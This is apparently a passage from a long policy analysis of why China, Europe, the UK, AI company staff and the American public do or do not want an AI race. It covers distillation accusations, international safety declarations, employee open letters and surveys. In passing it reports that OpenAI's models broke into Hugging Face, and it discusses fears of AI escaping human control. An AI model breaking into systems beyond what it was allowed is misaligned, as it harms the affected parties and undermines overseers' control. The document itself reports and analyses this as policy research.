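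The government's targets are better evidence, because officials have to meet them. China's limits on chip imports are better still, because they slow down its own AI developers. Beijing imposed them to favour domestic chipmakers, as Brookings notes. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI was a few years away and would decide the balance of power, they would be foolish to hold back their AI developers for the sake of a domestic chip industry. The limits affect those developers less than it seems, however, because some can use American chips in data centres abroad.

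Graylin compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence (the stag) by itself while China collects useful applications (the hares). Graylin needs to show that neither country can build superintelligence alone, but the comparison assumes it. One country might be able to build it without the other's help, and that possibility worries people in both capitals.

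### The case that China wants AGI too

The claim that Chinese companies seldom talk about AGI has become harder to defend. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech doesn't fit that. Chinese models have also improved. Zhou reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than a company needs for an industrial use such as running a mine.

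The state is also paying for some of what an AGI programme would need. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in the five-year plan it promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But the chip fund would make sense even without AGI, because China needs chips for cars, phones and weapons and wants a supply that the United States cannot cut off.

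Military use is a clearer sign of rivalry. Janes reports that the five-year plan prioritises what the Chinese armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and unmanned systems. But armed forces need systems they have tested and know how to use, and these are rarely the newest. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran because newer models had not passed certification. Strong military demand for AI therefore does not show that an army cares who builds AGI first.

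Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. The evidence suggests that the government puts growth and self-reliance first, while at least a few laboratories are aiming at AGI. Graylin says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025, so Beijing was not directing that work. He also notes that the state can redirect companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Beijing could therefore acquire an AGI programme quickly by taking over one that a private company had started.

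### The distillation accusations

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the developer some of the stronger model's abilities without most of the research and computing behind them. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the purpose is to build a competitor.

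In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Brookings takes the second view, because distillation has limits and Chinese laboratories publish genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

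Graylin offers a fuller defence. He says nearly all laboratories distil other models, including those of domestic rivals. American laboratories can see who queries their closed models, he argues, whereas anyone can run an open Chinese model privately and distil it without being noticed. He also doubts the charge of theft because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. His point about detection is a good one, but the share of papers doesn't answer the charge, because a company can employ excellent researchers and still copy a competitor's model to save time.

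Even if all the accusations are true, they are weak evidence of whether these companies want to reach AGI first. Distillation is a cheap way to stay close behind a leader, which suits a company that sells similar models for less. A laboratory that wanted to overtake the leader would still need its own research. Companies also have a reason to distill without state encouragement, since it saves them money.

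### Why give the models away?

Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models even though they are fighting to survive. Graylin argues that each had its own commercial reason. Alibaba wanted to sell more cloud computing, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models. Open weights also help companies short of chips, because customers who run a model on their own machines supply the computing power. Free models also hurt competitors that charge for access. Zhou describes them as a strong challenge to earning unusually high profits from closed models.

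Liang gave 36Kr a different reason, saying that open source was more a matter of culture than of commerce and that contributing to it earned a company respect. That is close to a pure prestige motive, although respect also helps with recruitment. In a study by MIT and Hugging Face that ifeng cites, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide over a year and American ones for 15.8%. The government welcomes such figures too, but downloads are free and don't show how many people went on to use the models.

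Open models are a source of influence for the Chinese state. In AI Plus, the State Council promised to help poorer countries build AI capabilities, and a country that builds its services on Alibaba's models has less need for American ones. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have also promoted open-weight models partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. But attackers can adapt these models too.

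Graylin concludes that open release grew out of commercial competition, not a national strategy. The exceptions to open release support his conclusion. ByteDance has kept its popular Doubao chatbot closed, and Alibaba is debating whether to publish less to protect its revenue. Neither company would have that choice if Beijing required openness. The government has encouraged a practice that companies already found useful.

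### Did export controls strengthen the drive for self-reliance?

China's wish for self-reliance predates American chip controls. The State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017, five years before the broad controls of 2022. The controls changed the incentives of Chinese companies. A developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with slower Chinese ones, so domestic chipmakers lose the customers they need to improve. Once Washington cut off the better chips, developers had to help build the alternative their government already wanted.

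Graylin says that the controls have clearly accelerated Chinese alternatives, which he puts one to two generations behind the best Western products. He admits that the controls have also limited Chinese capabilities in the short term. Both effects are plausible. Controls hold back Chinese laboratories today but may leave Washington with less leverage in ten years. The short-term limits matter most if AGI arrives by 2030, while a long contest over markets would make the growth of Chinese alternatives more important. It is hard to say how much the controls have accelerated those alternatives, because China was spending heavily on chips anyway.

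The controls may also have changed what Chinese leaders think the contest is about. To them, American restrictions on chips, then chip-making tools, then rented computing abroad look like an effort to hold China back generally, whatever American officials say about AGI. That gives the Chinese government a security reason to build its own supply even if it expects nothing extraordinary from AI.

### What would change an observer's mind?

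A national plan that gave AGI a budget and a deadline would be strong evidence that Beijing had joined the race American officials describe. So would an order pooling the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek for a single training run, because it would give up the commercial competition that the government has so far encouraged. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models publicly, the evidence would be more ambiguous, because Beijing might be guarding a strategic asset or Alibaba might have decided to charge for its work.

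On the other hand, a Chinese AI law that delayed a leading model for safety reasons would show the government was willing to give up speed. Evidence that Liang or Wu had settled for models good enough to sell would weaken the claim that their companies are trying to build AGI.

Outsiders would learn the most about Chinese AI companies' aims if the chip shortage suddenly ended, whether through American licences, Chinese import permits or better Chinese chips. At present, a company that wants AGI and a company that wants customers both have to ration chips. With plenty of chips, the first would train much larger models and the second would mostly serve more users, and outsiders could see the difference in their spending.

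## What do the EU and the UK want from AI competition?

Europe also wants to be self-reliant in AI, though less strongly than China. It buys nearly all its advanced AI chips and most of its best models from American companies. The EU's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is well behind the leaders. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. European governments nonetheless talk about AI as a race. Their plans seek economic growth, less dependence on foreign suppliers, security, and standing as a maker of rules or a scientific power.

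These aims don't all require speed. Only standing clearly depends on where a country ranks. A country can grow its economy by using good AI that others built, and it can be independent with the second-best model if nobody can take that model away.

### What the strategies ask for

The main EU document is the *AI Continent Action Plan*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2025. The Commission wrote that the "global race for leadership in AI is far from over" and called for action on computing, data, the use of AI in industry, skills and simpler compliance with the EU's AI Act. Most of this is ordinary growth policy. Open Future's page tracking the policy, also titled *AI Continent Action Plan*, describes it as a shift towards industrial competitiveness alongside regulation.

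The computing chapter is more ambitious. The Commission expected the next generation of models to move towards AGI, and it wanted "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres, to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Such models would be at least 70 times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Commission said these centres were essential for competing globally and keeping Europe's "strategic autonomy".

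The Commission justified its concern about supply chains by citing the pandemic and "the latest geopolitical developments". An accompanying footnote refers to a January 2025 statement in which two commissioners objected to an American rule that would have limited chip sales to some EU countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, but the footnote shows that Brussels worried about supply from the United States at least as much as from China.

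The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025, with about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI in health care, manufacturing, energy and other sectors. The Commission also urged public bodies to consider European and open-source products first. These measures serve growth and independence, but the two goals conflict whenever the American product is better.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, put growth first. Clifford wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it, and proposed a government unit to back British companies at the frontier. But the government also welcomed American technology companies' promise in September 2025 to invest £31 billion in Britain, which suggests that fear of dependence on foreign companies was not its main motive.

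### How much money is behind the language?

The European Commission hopes to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. The EU and its member states would provide grants and guarantees, but much of the money would have to come from companies and other private investors.

| Programme | Computing | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and "AI factories" | Up to 25,000 advanced chips at the largest sites | €10 billion, 2021–2027 | Investment total expected in April 2025 |
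| EU gigafactories | Over 100,000 chips each | €20 billion for up to five | Target for public and private money |
| EFAI, a European research laboratory | 100 million chip-hours a year | €800 million over five years, plus public computing time | Private commitments, December 2026 |
| UK public computing for AI research | Twenty times the early 2025 capacity by 2030 | Part of £2 billion for the action plan | Target |
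| UK model testing, cyber defence and protection of public services | – | £700 million | Two rounds of government funding |

The gigafactory budget is roughly right for the number of chips. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. A fifth of €20 billion is about $4.6 billion (at $1.15 to the euro), which leaves $1.6 billion for the building, networking and power supply. But the whole €20 billion isn't enough to catch the leaders. It equals about 11 months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its 2026 rate, or less than 12 days of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect this year.

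Britain's target is similar in size to one gigafactory. The government promised to multiply its computing capacity by 20, and nearly all of the starting capacity came from Britain's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Reaching the target would take about 109,000 chips of the same kind, or fewer newer ones.

Europe's governments may be unable to afford more, because the EU's own budget is small and Europe has no equivalent of Google's advertising profits. But in 2025 they also seemed not to see falling behind in AI as a threat comparable to Russia. That year the EU set up a €150 billion loan programme for weapons, more than seven times the gigafactory target. This comparison overstates the difference in priority, because loans are easier to offer than grants.

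### The argument about dependence

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis made in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that the United States and China compete for primacy while everyone else competes over the terms of their dependence. Advanced AI needs chips, energy, data, cloud computing and skilled people, and a few companies control several of these. Späth thinks that no state outside the United States and China can secure all of them, however much it spends, so the others can only choose their suppliers, spread their purchases and bargain.

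Späth adds that these states don't need frontier models of their own, because open models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months, a pattern he calls the "rubber-band dynamic". If he is right, a government that spends billions trying to match OpenAI is pursuing the wrong goal.

The rubber band is the weak point, as Späth partly accepts when he says it works only "for now". Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Alibaba is already debating whether to publish less. A government can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but only if it has the chips to run it. A delay of a few months may also be too long in cyber defence. For example, a European hospital or bank that Anthropic left out of its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview could not use the model to look for flaws in its own software.

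American AI developers also depend on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Dutch government bargaining power that building gigafactories would not, though using it would hurt ASML, which needs its customers and American suppliers.

Späth's distinction matters for the race because fear of dependence differs somewhat from the geopolitical motive of wanting to lead. A state that fears being cut off could be satisfied with a reliable contract, two competing suppliers or a good open model, even if a rival were ahead. Its attempts at independence may still intensify the race if they produce more developers.

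### A European laboratory

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), it is a non-profit laboratory that will combine public computing time with €800 million from private partners. The French president's office presented it as a venture in "sovereign AI research" in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

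Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, puts EFAI's computing at 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running constantly (100 million divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), less than half the number in the largest AI factories. Private funding comes to €160 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in every day in the third quarter. EFAI will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. That makes sense for a laboratory that can't afford to compete on size, though its founders may also hope to find a design that lets them overtake today's leaders.

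Several states share EFAI, but it isn't a fully joint project, because Mistral will carry on separately. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies agreed at about the same time to work together to "win the AI race". They expect their projects to yield up to €150 billion a year, so "winning" seems to mean using AI profitably in industry.

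### Who signed which declaration?

European governments have also sought international rules, and their appeals emphasised danger more than the 2025 strategies did. In September 2026, Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's president. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds. They said these measures must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

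Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said American inaction was part of the reason for the initiative. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, quote him as saying he hears from the American president that only beating China matters.

President Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which commits developers to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies promise to share warnings of serious incidents and publish test results in a common format. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*,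 Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration does not require companies to develop AI more slowly.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on the first day. By the next day the Dutch list had nine, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone as additions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not.

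| Government | September call, first list | Paris Call, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France | Not listed | Signed, as host |
| United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
| Germany and the European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
| United States | Not listed | Took part in the talks but did not sign |
| China | Not listed | Not listed |

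France stayed out of the September call led by Norway and Finland, then led the Paris Call seven weeks later. Britain was also absent from the September call and is now promoting a third appeal. This looks like competition for standing, but the texts also differ. The September call asks for mandatory testing and perhaps a new institution, while the Paris Call is loose enough for companies to sign, and France may have wanted to spare Mistral stricter rules. Both declarations were also open to later signatures, so a government missing from an early list may just have been slow to sign.

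Three weeks after the Paris Call, Macron's office issued the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (Élysée, 2026). France evidently wants to be known for both safety and industrial strength, and sees no contradiction between them.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The UK has changed its position more than France. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China had signed, and complained that the text contained too little about national security. On 30 November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which the UK will chair in 2027.

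The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on them, and the public must have reason to trust that AI serves good ends. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had asked Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, to publish its briefing to him. The institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

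Fear is probably part of Burnham's motive. An attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that month, apparently with the help of AI tools, had made the subject more urgent at home. Burnham's office says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. This spending also fits a motive of fear, since none of it pays for a British rival to Claude.

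Standing also matters to Britain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented the country as an "honest broker" in September. He is offering other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would increase Britain's influence as well as make their models safer. He has also named the agreement after the city where he was mayor.

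The Compact is still a proposal, and no other government has signed it. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken the text or block it.

### Why would they join a joint project?

European governments might take part in a joint frontier AI project to reduce danger, to gain access to the technology or to improve their standing. They would probably say in public that they wanted to reduce danger, whatever their motive, so their conditions for joining would be better evidence of their motive than their public statements.

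A government that mainly feared AI would care most about inspection and the power to stop a training run. It might accept a project in the United States with an American director. But it might also prefer a treaty, because Europe does so little frontier development that its main contribution to safety could be supervising others. The September call is for supervision rather than a shared laboratory.

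Members that joined to get access to AI would make different demands, such as guaranteed computing time, copies of the models and a promise that no member could be cut off. The EU already shares computing through a supercomputer network that includes Britain, Norway, Türkiye and other countries outside the EU, and the Commission cites CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as the inspiration for its gigafactories. Access seems the most likely reason for the EU to join, since most of its plans are about having AI to use. But a joint project could make Europe more dependent by leaving it with one supplier instead of several, so the EU would want votes as well as access.

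Britain might accept less access because its AI Security Institute already tests some leading models before release and its government has been more relaxed about American suppliers. Britain would probably care more about having a prominent role in testing, which would help both safety and the country's international standing.

Britain would also have little to give up, because Google would decide what happens to DeepMind. France would have to ask Mistral to stop competing at the frontier, a few weeks after helping to launch another laboratory. France would probably want to join the project and keep both laboratories.

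## What do AI researchers and company staff say about the race?

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement about the pace of frontier AI. They see the work as it happens, while European governments judge that pace mostly from what the companies tell them and from tests of nearly finished models.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories say AI could make the future much better, but this isn't guaranteed. They say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In their view, society may need the option to buy time, but competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down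 alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting progress.

The AI workers are not asking anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

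GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* with the first day's list of signatories and their comments. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 anonymous. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the total passed 1,200 the next day and reached 1,324 by 2 August. The last column of the table gives estimates by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask used slightly later counts from the same evening and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

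| Employer | Signatures, 28 July | Share of signatures | Public comments | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 22 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 15 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 16 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 14 | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | 3 | – |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 70 | – |

The Google estimate is probably too high. Trask seems to have divided by DeepMind's headcount alone, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. Mowshowitz adds that well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, and that xAI was conspicuously missing.

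The signatories were self-selected, so their views may differ a good deal from those of the roughly 96% of staff who didn't sign. Signing also carried little professional risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed the statement within a day. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some of them may have expected trouble from managers, colleagues or strangers online.

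### Whom the signatories blame

Seventy signatories left a public comment. The next table sorts the comments by the groups they describe as competing or pushing development forward, and a comment can count under more than one group. Comments that mention a race, competition or pressure without specifying whose have their own row. A call for coordination doesn't count as a mention of pressure.

| Pressure named | All comments | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Others |
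|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival countries | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Investors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal or company ambition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A race or pressure, but not whose | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 48 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 |

The first column adds up to 74 because four comments name both companies and countries. The number that name companies could be anywhere from seven to ten, depending on how one reads three borderline comments, so the lead over countries means little. The commenters had also just read a statement that blames companies and countries in the same sentence.

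OpenAI's staff wrote six of the seven comments about rival countries. Anthropic's staff wrote none, not even to answer their leaders' warnings about China, which are the company's main argument against slowing down. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small and many of the Anthropic comments are very short. (One reads, in full, "Seat belts and speed limits save lives".)

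Only three comments mention China by name. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks that coordination between American labs could be straightforward and that an arms race with China is a much larger threat. Two Google engineers mention China as a possible partner, and one writes that it has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) offers some support for this, noting that China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and has held safety talks with Washington. But Hajdari also finds no sign that Beijing wants to slow down. Eleven days before the employees' statement, China launched its own AI governance body, with 29 founding countries and without the United States, Britain or the EU.

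If Zhao is right, a joint project with only American participants would solve the easier half of the problem. Other signatories disagree about who has to take part. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes that it can't work unless everyone does it.

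Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mention antitrust law as an obstacle. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking laws against collusion. American companies may therefore keep racing partly because they are afraid to make an agreement that several of them would welcome. This legal obstacle isn't a motive for racing, and Congress could remove it without China's cooperation.

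No commenter names ambition as a motive. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta comes closest, with an appeal to hold AI accountable "beyond ego". But few people would accuse their own managers of vanity in a signed public comment, so we can infer very little about the prestige motive from the absence of such comments.

### What surveys have asked

No representative survey of frontier company staff exists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an internal survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company used to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The survey did not cover why Anthropic was building the model.

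Surveys of AI researchers in general are more common. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the newest one favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. It also doesn't show whether respondents blame the pace on OpenAI, China or nobody in particular.

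Older surveys mostly asked for predictions. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that researchers feared such outcomes before the present competition began, but it can't explain why companies race.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the largest survey with a question about speed, conducted in June and July 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the automation of much AI research. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations,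 so few can have worked at frontier companies.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten respondents to the survey disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want fast development. This conflicts with the expectation that belief in AGI makes researchers cautious, although the mission motive could explain it.

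The researchers also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers. About 3.2% of the answers (roughly 119) mentioned development for profit, 2.1% the technology companies, 1.6% speed and 0.2% (roughly 7) geopolitics. These shares do not rank the motives behind the race. The geopolitics category covers the worry that AI will cause international conflict, not the belief that conflict makes companies hurry, so a respondent who believed that fear of China drove the whole race might still have answered "jobs".

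Chinese researchers are nearly absent from this evidence. In the 2024 survey, about 8% of those who gave a country (some 300 people) worked in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report their answers separately. The survey was only in English and went to people who had published in English. At least 98% of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for four American companies, which is unsurprising for a request to the US government.

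### Interviews with people inside

The best systematic evidence from people in frontier companies is a set of interviews from August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left such companies. The rest came mainly from universities. Ten joined through personal networks or because other participants recommended them. The sample is small and not random, but the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, which gave participants time to explain their reasons.

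The interviewers asked whether companies would sell AI that could do AI research or keep it for themselves. In 12 interviews, participants said that companies might keep it to preserve a competitive advantage. In 10, they said that companies might have to sell it because they need revenue and investors. A start-up founder said that the labs "need to and want to win against each other", and that they have to raise another $20 billion every year. His answer combined rivalry, which is close to the prestige motive, with the demands of investors, and people inside the labs probably experience the two together as well.

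Participants often mentioned competition for customers and capital, but they used it to predict opposite behaviour, so it is little help in judging which behaviour to expect. The worry that commercial pressure would take priority over safety came up in only three interviews, although 20 of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

One participant, a professor from China, said Chinese companies were "very application oriented" and just wanted to make money with AI. He also said people in China did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. This agrees with the Brookings account of Chinese priorities, but it is one person's impression from 2025, and Zhipu and Tencent have since talked openly about self-improving AI.

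### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible words for the press but expressed fear in private.

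Coxon is a good witness to what colleagues said, because he had worked at two competing companies and gave up a well-paid job to speak. He described the companies as racing to self-improving superintelligence, but did not say whom they were trying to beat. His posts are therefore much better evidence that the companies take risks they privately fear than of why they take them.

Some earlier departures gave clearer evidence of commercial motives. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His testimony is a little weaker because he then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them back, but he didn't know that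 when he refused. If we weigh evidence by what people risk to give it, his refusal counts for more than a thousand signatures on a statement that employers endorsed.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, answered Coxon within an hour and a half. He agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger and Coxon had seen much of the same company and disagreed mainly about whether trying its best was enough. Jakub Pachocki, who stayed on as OpenAI's chief scientist, had written two days before Coxon resigned that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

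Other staff defend the pace more directly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the statement but doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposes stopping and told followers who want faster progress that they shared the goal of ending death and disease. This mission motive would be a reason to hurry even without a competitor. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and would accept a slowdown only if competitors slowed down too.

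### What staff can see

Employees can see deadlines, how long testers get, what managers say at meetings and which projects lose computing power, even if they don't know what the board is thinking. The most valuable comments on *Pacing the Frontier* report such details from the commenters' own workplace or industry. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that safety teams have to sprint every few months to keep up with new risks. His colleague Grace Atwood describes safety getting brief attention before everyone goes "right back to the race again".

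Most staff don't know why the board approved a release date, what investors asked for in private or what officials said in a classified briefing. When a manager tells a team to finish before Google does, that may not be the reason that persuaded the chief executive. Staff also notice a rival that hires their friends more easily than they notice a government that works through export rules. So even if most staff blamed other companies for the race, geopolitics could still be a strong motive for senior leaders.

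Pay can affect the answers too, because many employees own shares. Anthropic went public less than four months after the statement. The help requested in the statement is for a slowdown that would bind every company, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders less than a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The request may still be sincere, since someone who feared AI and didn't care about money might make it too.

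Belief may motivate lab staff more than money does. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs, so the labs are partly staffed by people who already expected AI to transform the world. These people are quicker than most to see both the promise and the danger. Company leaders also encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI with one another, whereas one academic said that raising it in a university could make a person look like "a crackpot". Coxon, who no longer had anything to sell, insisted that the talk of danger was not a marketing stunt. Outsiders sometimes suspect that it is, because a product that could end the world sounds impressive.

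An outside organisation could get better evidence by surveying a random sample of the companies' staff, if the companies agreed to share their staff lists. It would guarantee anonymity and ask how much later the next model would come out if OpenAI, or DeepSeek, closed tomorrow. Researchers, safety testers and finance staff would probably give different answers, and it would be useful to know how much they differ.

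## Do people in the United States and China want a race?

Pollsters have surveyed the public about AI far more thoroughly than anyone has surveyed AI company staff, at least in the United States. Their results can help test whether governments race partly because voters demand it. If Americans wanted to beat China whatever the consequences, a president who agreed to slow down might lose votes, and part of the geopolitical motive would come from the public.

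### Speed or safety

In 2025 Gallup polled American adults in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. The result is more credible because Gallup's partner had little reason to want a question that favoured caution.

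In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults wanted both the lead and the rules (80 + 79 − 100 = 59). They may have thought the country could have both, because Gallup did not tell them that slower development might let China win.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and told them that stricter AI rules could mean falling behind China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

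Newer polls were taken after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Most Republicans (54%) and most Democrats (76%) said too quickly.

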